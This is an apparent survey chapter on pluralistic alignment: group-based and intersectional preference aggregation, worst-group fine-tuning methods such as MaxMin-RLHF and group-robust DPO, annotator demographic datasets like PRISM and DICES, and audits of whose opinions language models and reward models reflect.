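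Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, show that the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Early algorithms kept a separate weight for every combination of group and prediction rule, which is impractical when there are many rules. Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2023), in *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret*, instead run one ordinary learning algorithm per group and combine the predictions, a design GLHF also uses. On medical cost data, their combined predictions were sometimes more accurate for a group than the best linear model fitted to that group alone, for the same reason that the age-based policy beats the northerners' best fixed lottery.

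A developer who wants to protect cells can add them to the list of groups. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) considers groups defined by any subset of a person's attributes. With ten attributes, each person belongs to 1,024 such groups, but the data needed for accurate prediction grows only with the logarithm of that number. The result weights each group's error by the group's size, so the guarantee is weak for very small groups.

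The same is true of GLHF. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,049 groups if each attribute can be yes, no or unspecified. Going from six groups to 59,049 would roughly triple the comparisons that the formula requires if the smallest group stayed the same size. But the smallest group might now have 0.1% of the population instead of 14%, which would multiply the requirement by almost 150. Protecting cells therefore requires many comparisons mainly because the cells are small.

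### Tests with coffee and simulated readers

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on two sets of ratings, treating each rating as a measure of utility. The first came from a public coffee tasting in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They set aside 375 people to help choose the groups, which left 3,369 respondents. The groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with limited coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home.

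In the second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. The researchers combined its ratings into 1,497 simulated respondents.

Each respondent in the training data contributed one simulated comparison, and the researchers measured utility with the ratings of people left out of training. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group.

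| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal probabilities, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, the worst-served group got roughly 93% of its best achievable utility under GLHF and 78% under Nash learning. Nash learning, which trains one lottery for everybody, left this group worse off than no training at all. When the policies could move further from equal probabilities, the worst-served group did even worse under Nash learning but better under GLHF. GLHF mainly benefited groups with unusual tastes, and the methods hardly differed for the population as a whole, with a distortion of 0.99 under GLHF and 1.01 under Nash learning.

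These results support the method, but the design of the tests favoured it. The researchers deliberately included groups whose preferences differed from those of the population, and they had explored the coffee data before choosing the groups. In the second study, the rating model's instructions contained the same attributes that later defined the groups, so groups and ratings were likely to be linked from the start. The comparison methods all ignored group membership, so the tests don't show whether GLHF is better than other methods that use it.

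The tests also provide little evidence about the theorem. In the main tests, simulated respondents always chose the option they had rated higher, which makes both η and D infinite. With η at 4, GLHF still had the lower worst-group distortion, at 1.09 versus 1.27 for coffee and 1.06 versus 1.32 for the answers. But about 3,000 comparisons are too few for the guarantee to be informative, since the formula gives a margin above 100 percentage points for the smallest coffee group. GLHF did far better in these tests than its worst-case bound guarantees.

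Neither study trained a language model. GLHF assigned probabilities to four coffees or six fixed answers, whereas a language model must write new responses to prompts no annotator has seen.

### Utility for a group and shares within it

A policy can give a group good average utility without giving it a proportional share of influence. The policy that gives b to the young and c to the old satisfies the guarantee for all five groups in the earlier table. Across the population, it gives b 52% of the time and c 48% of the time, the same split as the lottery that failed intersectional proportionality. The 24 young northerners and old southerners still never get their favourite, although they now always get their second choice.

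Listing the four cells as groups solves this. The best lottery for each cell always gives that cell's favourite response, so all 100 people get what they want. Across the whole population, the four responses appear 12%, 40%, 36% and 12% of the time, which satisfies intersectional proportionality without rationing.

This solution works only for differences that appear in the records. Suppose 20 of the 36 old northerners wanted c, the other 16 wanted d, and no recorded attribute distinguished them. Always giving c could maximise the cell's average utility and achieve a distortion of 1, even though 16 people would never get their favourite. Random dictatorship within the cell would give d 44% of the time. A developer who cares about proportional shares would need a rule like that inside each group.

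Overlaps can also make a policy look better than it is. Brodkey and colleagues describe three equally large sets of people who all value response A at 1 and B at 0. One group contains the first and second sets, and another contains the second and third. A policy that gives A only to the second set has a distortion of 2 for each group but 3 for the whole population, because the second set counts in both groups. Adding the whole population as another group guards against this.

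The protection that the formal guarantee offers therefore depends largely on which groups are chosen. Rothblum and Yona warn that a decision-maker who wanted to discriminate against a group could delete the data needed to define it, and the guarantee would still hold for the remaining groups.

### Knowing who is asking

GLHF needs each user's group memberships whenever it answers. A service with accounts may have this information, but some users will be anonymous, some records will be wrong, and some people won't want a model to use their age or religion. The developer can treat anyone with no known memberships as belonging only to the group that contains everyone. These users then all get the same lottery, so people who protect their privacy lose the benefits of the method.

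Knowing a user's groups helps only if membership predicts what people want, which the developer has to check for each attribute and topic. Even where membership is predictive, the policy treats a young person with unusual views like any other young person. The developer could ask users about their preferences directly, but answering takes effort and the answers may not cover a new topic. Halpern and colleagues also raise the concern that personalisation in general may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

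Utility also reflects how much people like an answer, whether or not it is true. Two of the six answers about the sky were false, including a charming story about the wind carrying colour up from the sea. Few of the simulated respondents liked these answers best. If some group had, GLHF would have learned to give that group a false answer more often, so the developer would need to screen responses for accuracy first.

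Finally, some answers must be the same for everybody, such as a summary at the top of a shared web page or a rule about whether to help with requests that could harm other people. If old and young people want different rules, knowing a user's age doesn't help, because the rule also affects people who never made the request. GLHF can then learn only one lottery for everyone, and in both studies that version served the worst-off group about as badly as Nash learning did.

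## Fine-tuning experiments with feedback from different groups

The coffee tests in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* involved choosing among a few fixed options. Other researchers have tuned language models on feedback split by group. Most of them try to raise the score of whichever group the model serves worst, rather than give each group influence in proportion to its size.

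### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, started this line of work with a lower bound on how badly a single reward model serves a subgroup. Suppose 90% of a minority and 10% of the majority prefer y to z, and the minority supplies 20% of the labels. The pooled vote for y is then 26%, which is 64 percentage points from the minority's vote but only 16 from the majority's. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they prove that

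distance between the pooled weights and the group's own weights ≥ ε × (1 − s) / (4D)

where s is the group's share of the data, D is an upper limit on the size of the features, and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups, ε is the gap between their votes, here 0.8. A second theorem turns this distance into a minimum loss of reward, compared with a model tuned for that group alone. The minimum rises as the group's share falls and as the policy moves further from the starting model.

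Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for single-reward training. But if groups want different responses, any fixed lottery falls short of some group's ideal, including one trained by their own method. That method, MaxMin-RLHF, works as follows:

1. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's labels.
2. It retrains each reward model on its own annotators, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle.
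3. It finds the reward model that gives the current policy the lowest average score, updates the policy to raise that score, and repeats.

The first two steps find preference groups without any recorded attributes, but they need to know which labels came from the same person.

In a small test with the language model GPT-2, 80% of the simulated feedback favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. These two preferences are compatible, so the test provides little evidence about groups that want opposite things.

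A larger test used the open model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from three pairs of groups with different tastes. When one group had ten times as many annotators as the other, a single reward model correctly predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the tuned model's answer to the original model's. The first figure in each cell is for the group that was larger in the unequal mix.

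| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned its reward models from equal groups, so the second row is the fairest comparison. MaxMin-RLHF's gains over that row range from about 1 to 8 percentage points. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of around 7 points, although all six differences favour MaxMin-RLHF.

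### When the worst-off group is also small

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested what happens when the minority supplies little data. In its version of the film review test, MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20% before the two groups came close to parity. MaxMin-RLHF is designed to help the minority, but at smaller shares its reward model is trained on too few minority labels to estimate that group's preferences accurately.

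Their alternative learns a set of shared traits from everyone's labels, and uses each group's own labels only to learn how much that group cares about each trait. They compared the methods on reviews and school mathematics problems, again with two simulated groups. On the mathematics problems, the majority wanted brief answers and the minority wanted detailed explanations, and both gave some weight to correctness. The table shows the minority's average score. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.42 on mathematics.

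| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was tiny. In the mathematics test, separate reward models did better once the minority reached 15%.

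This could matter for cells because they often contain very few people. In the 100-person example, a reward model for the 12 young northerners could learn from the other young people about choices that depend on age, and from the other northerners about choices that depend on region. The approach would work less well for a cell whose views aren't a mixture of traits found elsewhere. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test overlapping groups.

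### Worst-group training without a reward model

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea to direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. They minimise the training loss of the group with the highest loss. Each group has a weight. After a comparison from group g, the algorithm multiplies that group's weight by

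exp(step size × loss × N / N_g)

where N is the total number of comparisons and N_g is the number from group g. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1, and uses the group's weight to decide how strongly the comparison changes the policy. Dividing by N_g makes up for the fact that small groups appear less often, so a group's size gives it no advantage.

One experiment fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on survey answers from Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). In each comparison, the preferred response was the country's most common answer and the rejected one was another option chosen at random. Averaged over five runs, the method produced lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country than ordinary training did, by putting more weight on the two countries where the model had started out worst. The preferred responses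 included only each country's most common answer, so a large minority within a country had no influence.

The prompt also named the country, so the policy was group-conditioned and could give different answers for Egypt and Japan. The groups were therefore competing for the model's limited capacity more than for probability. Naming the group is simple when the groups are countries and each respondent lives in only one. A respondent who is both young and from the north would need a prompt that named both groups, and training on single-attribute labels would include no such prompts.

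Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that worst-group training can lower average performance, and they offer a setting that balances worst-group and average results. They also find that worst-group training has little advantage over standard methods when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally easy to learn. *MPO* (2025) instead mixes separately tuned policies after training.

### Why this is not proportional

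The MaxMin-RLHF objective doesn't include the groups' sizes. Suppose 999 people value y at 1 and z at 0.5, while one person values y at 0 and z at 0.4. If that person is listed as a group, they are worse off than everybody else under any lottery over y and z. The policy that maximizes the objective therefore always chooses z, which raises that person's utility from 0 to 0.4 and lowers everybody else's from 1 to 0.5, compared with always choosing y.

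It can also be unclear which group is worst off. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 1 to every score in one group's reward model changes none of its predictions, but it can change which group has the lowest average reward. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this by comparing losses. However, if a group is evenly split on a comparison, its average loss on that comparison can't fall below log 2, about 0.69. Training may keep adding weight to a group whose loss it can't reduce further because its members disagree.

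The result also depends on which groups the developer lists. The table shows the lottery that is best for the worst-off group in the 100-person example. Here, people value their favourite response at 1 and everything else at 0, the policy is one lottery for everybody, and there is no KL penalty.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, old, northerners and southerners listed | 0% | 49% | 51% | 0% |
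| The four cells listed | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| People who rank it first | 12% | 40% | 36% | 12% |

When the list contains the four single-attribute groups, b is the most common favourite among the young and among southerners, and c is the most common among the old and among northerners. Moving probability to a or d would leave at least one of these groups worse off. With b at 49% and c at 51%, members of each group get their favourite 38% of the time on average. The 24 young northerners and old southerners never get theirs, but this can't be seen from the listed groups' averages.

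When the list contains the four cells, each cell's favourite gets 25%. Young northerners then get about twice their share, while young southerners get much less than theirs. Even a cell with a single member would get 25% for its favourite.

The list makes no difference with the graded utilities used earlier, where people value their four responses at 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Both lists select lotteries in which a and b have a combined probability of one half, as do a and c. Any such lottery gives every person a utility of 0.5. The choice of groups therefore matters most when people care mainly about getting their favourite response.

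### Minimum, average and adaptive weights

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compares several ways of combining groups' scores. In federated training, each group keeps its own data. A central server sends the model's answers to the groups, each group returns scores, and the server combines the scores to update the model.

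The experiments used Gemma-2-2B and 2,554 survey questions, with each country as a group. The model had to predict the share of people choosing each option, or rank the options by popularity, without being told which country it was answering for. Each country's feedback was a score for how close the output was to that country's answers. Survey data were missing for many questions, so a separate model trained on the surveys estimated the missing answers.

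A worst-group rule again ignores group size in this task. If 80% of people in one country and 20% in another say yes, the rule gives a prediction of 50%, even if the first country has nine times as many people and 74% of the combined population says yes. The average rule also ignores population, because it gives every country equal weight.

The researchers' adaptive rule gives more weight to groups that have scored badly in the past. A group whose past score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. The table shows ranking results for the model trained on a Borda-style measure, which gives more credit for placing the most popular options correctly.

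| Rule for combining scores | Average country | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Highest score | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Lowest score | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The rule meant to protect the worst-served country did slightly worse for that country than any other rule. This may be because it takes the lowest score separately for each question, so it keeps switching between countries instead of helping the one that does worst overall. When the model predicted shares, the four rules often gave nearly identical results.

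*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) refined the adaptive rule, tested it on three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, and added surveys of demographic groups in the United States. On these surveys, the adaptive rule beat the others for Gemma-2-2B on both average similarity (0.872) and worst-group similarity (0.842), where 1 is a perfect match. Across all the tests, it improved the worst group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. But for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the lowest-score rule had a higher average when predicting shares (0.823 against 0.780).

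The American groups overlap. The groups plotted in the results are Protestants, conservatives, men, people earning at least $100,000, southerners, white people, people who didn't finish high school, and Republicans. One person could belong to all eight, though many Americans belong to none. Someone in several of these groups influences several of the scores that the server combines.

Both studies also report a fairness index, which is 1 when every group has the same score, even if that score is low. They use the estimated answers as the target in both training and testing, so the tests can't detect errors in those answers.

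### Comparing answers with a group's usual reward

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) changes a step in group relative policy optimisation, a widely used training method in which a "group" is a batch of answers to one prompt. The standard method rewards an answer for scoring above the batch's average. The new version compares the answer's reward with the average reward of all past answers for people with similar preferences, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of those rewards.

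Suppose three answers to a user earn rewards of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, while answers to people with similar tastes usually earn 0.30. The standard method discourages the first answer. The new method encourages all three because each earns more than 0.30. The difference matters for groups whose rewards are usually low because their wishes are hard to satisfy.

The main test used viewing histories from a dataset of about 6,000 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. The researchers sorted users into clusters and trained Qwen3-8B to choose from a short list the film each user watched next.

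| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best-served and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Separate averages for each cluster within a batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning, which infers hidden preferences | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Averages over each cluster's past answers | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

The new method raised accuracy without widening the gap between clusters of users. Variational preference learning was almost as accurate but roughly doubled that gap, which average accuracy alone would not show. The benefit depended on good clusters and disappeared when the researchers assigned users to clusters at random.

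They also trained models to write book reviews, song reviews and descriptions of music. A language model judge preferred the new method's book reviews and music descriptions in every cluster. The book review clusters were based on star ratings, so they separated favourable from unfavourable reviews more than they separated kinds of people.

### Ratings from 1,095 people

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected feedback from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants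 did.

The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to tune seven models, each with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers and agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

| Contrast | Quality measured | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Women's feedback minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' feedback minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
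| White participants' feedback minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant, so the source of the feedback changed the models' behaviour. But the study doesn't show that each group preferred the model trained on its own ratings. GPT-4o-mini applied one standard to every model, which may be closer to some groups' idea of emotional awareness than to others'.

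How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect. Each response had about three ratings, and raters disagreed in 85% of cases. The researchers trained models on five versions of the toxicity ratings and compared these models with untuned ones.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
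| First rating only | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's rating. Some of the difference may come from having more data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 responses, and the version that required unanimous ratings discarded most of them. But averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also leaves only one rating per response, so the information lost in a majority vote seems to matter too. More detailed ratings also helped. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with ratings on a five-point scale and by 0.198 when the researchers reduced them to agree or disagree.

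Lower toxicity isn't evidence of proportional influence, however, since some participants' views could still have no effect on the answers.

### What happens to people in several groups

None of these studies measured how well a model served people with a particular combination of attributes, such as conservative women.

| Study | Groups | Did they overlap? | Source of the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
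| Chakraborty and colleagues | Two preference groups | No | Simulated |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Two preference groups | No | Simulated |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Five countries | No | Real survey answers, plus synthetic tests |
| Srewa and colleagues, 2025 | Countries | No | Estimates based on real surveys |
| Srewa and colleagues, 2026 | Countries and American demographic groups | Only the American groups | Estimates based on real surveys |
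| Wang and colleagues | Clusters of users or reviews | No | Real users and reviewers, plus seven invented personas |
| Ali and colleagues | Gender, politics and ethnicity | Yes, but compared one attribute at a time | Real participants |

Ali and colleagues had the data to start studying this question, but their cells would have been small because their sample included 138 Black participants and 98 people who called themselves conservative.

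Other projects also tend to work with one attribute at a time. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) evaluates OpinionGPT, a model with eleven add-on modules, each tuned on text from a single demographic group, such as Germans, old people or conservatives. No module covers a combination of groups, such as old German conservatives. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that tunes each model on the five of 63 personas it represents worst, then retests all 63 to check whether it represents the others less well. The procedure trains on each persona's most common answer, so it loses minority views within a persona.

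*Population Fidelity* (2026) comes closest to measuring cells, because it checks demographic subgroups within countries after tuning models towards German or Mexican culture. Across 1,440 comparisons, German tuning made the models represent subgroups better in 42.5% of cases and worse in 49.7%, while Mexican tuning made them better in 40.8% and worse in 48.5%. Even within the target country, each type of tuning improved only 18 of 48 comparisons.

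## Surveys of annotators and audits of models

Tuning a model towards a country often failed its subgroups, possibly because people who share a nationality, or any other recorded attribute, still want different things from a model. A few large feedback datasets record who the annotators are, so researchers can check how far this is true. Other researchers audit existing models by comparing their answers and scores with the opinions of different groups.

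### Three datasets that record who the annotators are

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants wrote their own prompts, sometimes about their values or a controversial subject, and rated up to four replies from different models on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect". *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains people's safety ratings of conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. Raters said whether the chatbot's last message was harmful, biased, false or politically partisan, among other faults. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2025) released Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons from annotators who chose the best of four replies.

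| | PRISM | DICES (main US set) | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 104 | 3,603 |
| Location | Worldwide, with large UK and US samples | United States | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| People judging the same item | 1 | 104 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Balanced by | Age, ethnicity and gender, in the UK and US samples | Age combined with race | Age, gender and ethnicity, in a subset of 2,215 people |

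In PRISM, two groups' ratings can differ simply because the groups asked about different things. DICES avoids this because every rater judged all 350 conversations, but it has few raters. Community Alignment records which comparisons came from the same person, with a median of 67 per annotator. Researchers can therefore analyze how one person's judgments relate to each other, which they can't do with pooled votes.

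### How much group membership predicts

Kirk and colleagues first tested whether people's backgrounds predict what they talk about. Of the links they tested between an identity group and a topic, 11% were significant at a level where chance would produce about 1%. Older people, for example, discussed elections and travel more than younger people did. But the groups mostly shared the same subjects. Among small clusters of similar prompts, 84% of the clusters came from a mix of people at least as diverse as random sampling would produce. The prompts in one cluster, about whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven irreligious people.

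Preferences between models also varied by region. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this may be noise, since the order of the top ten models also changed in random samples of 100 people.

No model was the choice of a majority. In the US sample, the most popular one won 45% of the time when it appeared with other models chosen at random. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people pick one model for everyone. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white participants tended to pick a model that the US sample as a whole rated higher but that left non-white participants worse off.

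Community Alignment came with a separate survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts. Three of the four replies to each prompt differed along one dimension of values, such as traditional and religious versus secular. In every country, people's average choices clustered around the balanced replies, but a substantial share of people fell on each side of both main dimensions, so nationality leaves much of what a person wants unexplained.

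Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, 2023) estimated how much combinations of raters' attributes affect ratings beyond the effect of each attribute alone. They analysed 252 raters' judgments of 1,340 conversations, including the 350 in the main DICES set. Their statistical models give each rater and each conversation its own baseline, because some raters are stricter than others and some conversations are less safe.

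| Information in the model | Explained by attributes and collection phase | Explained in total, with baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines for raters and conversations only | 0% | 58.8% |
| Plus race, gender, age, education and collection phase | 28.1% | 60.4% |
| Plus combinations of race with each of the others | 29.7% | 60.4% |

Combinations raised the explained share by only 1.6 percentage points. The 28.1% overstates what demographics explain, because it includes the effect of the data-collection phase. The last phase used different conversations and only American raters, and the differences between phases were the largest in the study.

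These figures can also understate disagreement on particular topics, because the models behind them give each attribute the same effect in every conversation. If a group is stricter than average about some subjects and more lenient about others, these differences can cancel out. In one conversation, the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. 36% of the 25 white raters called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters.

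Some combinations of race and gender mattered, although neither had a clear effect alone. The model estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to. Analyzing race and gender separately would have missed these differences. The result for South Asian women may partly reflect where they lived, since the early phases included raters in India and the model had no separate term for country.

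*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Orlikowski and colleagues in which differences between individual annotators often exceeded differences between demographic groups. A policy with access to a user's group memberships probably has a modest advantage on average and a larger one on subjects where those groups have had different experiences. Safety ratings are only indirect evidence for this, however, because two people can agree that a reply is unsafe and still want different replies in its place.

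### Estimating what a small cell wants

Aroyo and colleagues planned for about ten people in each of 12 groups defined by age and race. If ten people split evenly on a question, the 95% margin of error is about 31 percentage points either way. Having them rate 350 conversations gives a precise picture of those ten people, but it doesn't make them more representative of the rest of their group. Even the 34-point gap between black and white raters in the lynching example has a margin of error of about 27 points.

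Demographic groups become even smaller as more attributes are combined. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) tabulates annotators by gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. Of the 22 combinations it lists for women, 11 had four annotators or fewer across English and Spanish, even after the researchers removed rare combinations.

Multilevel models offer a partial remedy by combining a cell's own data with evidence from larger groups. In a simple version, the estimate for a cell is

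w × (the cell's own average) + (1 − w) × (the prediction from larger groups)

with w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of people in the cell, σ measures how much people within a cell differ from each other, and τ measures how far cells typically lie from the predictions. The data from all the cells together determine τ. If most cells lie close to what age and region separately predict, τ is small and the model gives the prediction more weight.

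Suppose σ is 0.5 and τ is 0.1, so σ²/τ² is 25. In a cell of four people, three call a reply unsafe, while the prediction from their age and region is 50%. The cell's own average gets a weight of 4/29, or 14%, and the estimate is 53%. If 75 people in a cell of 100 had called the reply unsafe, the weight would be 80% and the estimate 70%.

This reduces error across cells on average, but it makes a small cell with unusual views look more like the rest. Intersectional proportionality is meant to protect such cells. A developer who used these estimates to set each cell's influence would weight the small cell correctly but might misrepresent its views.

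Homan and colleagues pool the baselines of individual raters and conversations in this way. But they estimate the combinations of race with other attributes as ordinary coefficients, with assumptions too weak to pull small groups strongly towards the rest, so their estimates for small groups are less reliable. For example, they report that education had a distinctive effect among Indigenous raters, but that finding compares education levels among only ten people.

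### What developers disclose about annotators

In papers such as OpenAI's on InstructGPT, developers give some information about whose feedback they have collected. In a comparison of public datasets, Zhang and colleagues count 115 annotators for the 169,352 comparisons in HH, which Anthropic released in 2022. HH doesn't record which annotator made which comparison, and Anthropic didn't balance the annotators by age, gender or ethnicity. An outside researcher therefore can't use HH to measure a group's influence or to give a group more weight.

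Meta's Community Alignment is much more detailed. Zhang and colleagues hired annotators through a data-labelling platform, paid them $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education, and published their choices along with their characteristics. The dataset is presented as a research resource, and its release does not show that Meta uses it to train its products. Google's DICES is likewise a benchmark for evaluating safety.

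Information about users is scarcer. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, found no public datasets from companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic that combined users' prompts with demographic data. Without such data, outsiders can't compare a model's annotators with its users. Even a full list of annotators wouldn't show how much each group influenced the model unless the company also explained how it had combined their labels and trained on them.

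### Whose opinions models reflect

Outside researchers can still test finished models. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared language models' answers to American opinion polls with those of demographic groups. In *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), Yang applied the same approach to seven open reward models. Yang used each model to score every possible answer to 493 poll questions, converted the scores into probabilities, and measured how close these were to the answers of 60 groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

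How well the reward models matched people overall depended mainly on the model. On questions built from PRISM, the match with the whole population ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But when groups were ranked by how well each model matched them, the order tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. If developers build on several such models, the same groups could be poorly represented each time.

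However, a group can look well represented on this measure because its members are divided, rather than because the model shares their views. Suppose 70% of a group chooses one of two answers. A reward model that scores both answers equally produces a 50 to 50 split and a match of 0.80. One that scores the majority's answer much higher produces a split of nearly 100 to 0 and a match of only about 0.70. If the group is split 55 to 45, the first model's match rises to 0.95.

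Song and colleagues tested eight reward models for differences between occupational groups, using academic fields as a proxy for occupation. Each model scored 2,000 real abstracts from each of eight fields. Every model gave some fields significantly higher average scores than others. These differences need not affect a tuned policy, because training depends only on the gaps between scores for the same prompt.

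Zhang and colleagues studied full replies instead of poll answers. They gave 21 language models the prompts from their survey and used GPT-4o to judge which values the replies reflected. In English, all the models' replies leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression. The range of values they covered matched the preferences of only 41% of the people surveyed.

This seems to conflict with Yang's finding about Southerners and people with less education, but the two audits used different models, questions and tasks (choosing poll answers and writing travel advice). Neither result is a general ranking of whose views AI systems reflect.

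The narrow range of replies also affects training, because annotators usually compare samples from a model. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of the four samples expressed traditional values, or none emphasised economic and physical security. An annotator who wanted such a reply could not choose it, so no rule for combining the labels could take that preference into account.

Asking one model to write four replies with "diverse values" raised the share of sets with at least one traditional reply from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues then trained models towards particular values, with an automated judge choosing the preferred replies. Models trained on ordinary samples beat the originals only slightly more often than chance, while those trained on the more varied replies won about 70% to 90% of the time.

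*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) is unusual because it audits combinations of three attributes. It treats a model as an extra annotator and checks which people's judgments of online content are closest to the model's. When the researchers built the models' profiles from other datasets, the models were consistently furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. When they instead used the dataset that these people had labelled, the closest groups varied from model to model. The audit covers only the ten largest combinations, so it provides no evidence about smaller ones.

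### Communities that people choose to join

People also belong to groups through shared interests. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) tested 17 models on 6,919 Reddit communities. Each model received a description of a community and had to choose which of about four comments the community's members had preferred. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. GPT-4o was right 39% of the time on this task, but 84% of the time when it had to identify which community had produced a pattern of votes. A model can apparently recognise a group but still predict its preferences poorly.

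Accuracy was lower for communities with few subscribers. Giving the models real conversations instead of a summary helped, which suggests that brief descriptions leave out useful information. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The votes are an imperfect record of what members want. Reddit publishes a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes, so a comment with 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes has the same score as one with 100 and 95. Lin and Wei had to estimate the underlying votes from each post's overall share of upvotes. A controversial comment could therefore be hard to tell from an ignored one, which matters when deciding whether a minority strongly supports a reply.

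### Opinions about issues and preferences over replies

People's answers to an opinion poll don't show what they want from a chatbot. Someone who opposes abortion might want a model to argue against it, present both sides or stay out of the debate, so a model that matched the poll perfectly could still disappoint that person.

Participants in PRISM first rated how important various qualities were in general, then explained what had mattered when they chose a reply. The two sets of answers were only weakly correlated. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the particular conversation, the models or the design of the task may have affected the results. Participants also disagreed about how important it was for a model to reflect their values, rating it 54 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. Most agreed, however, that replies should be factual and helpful.

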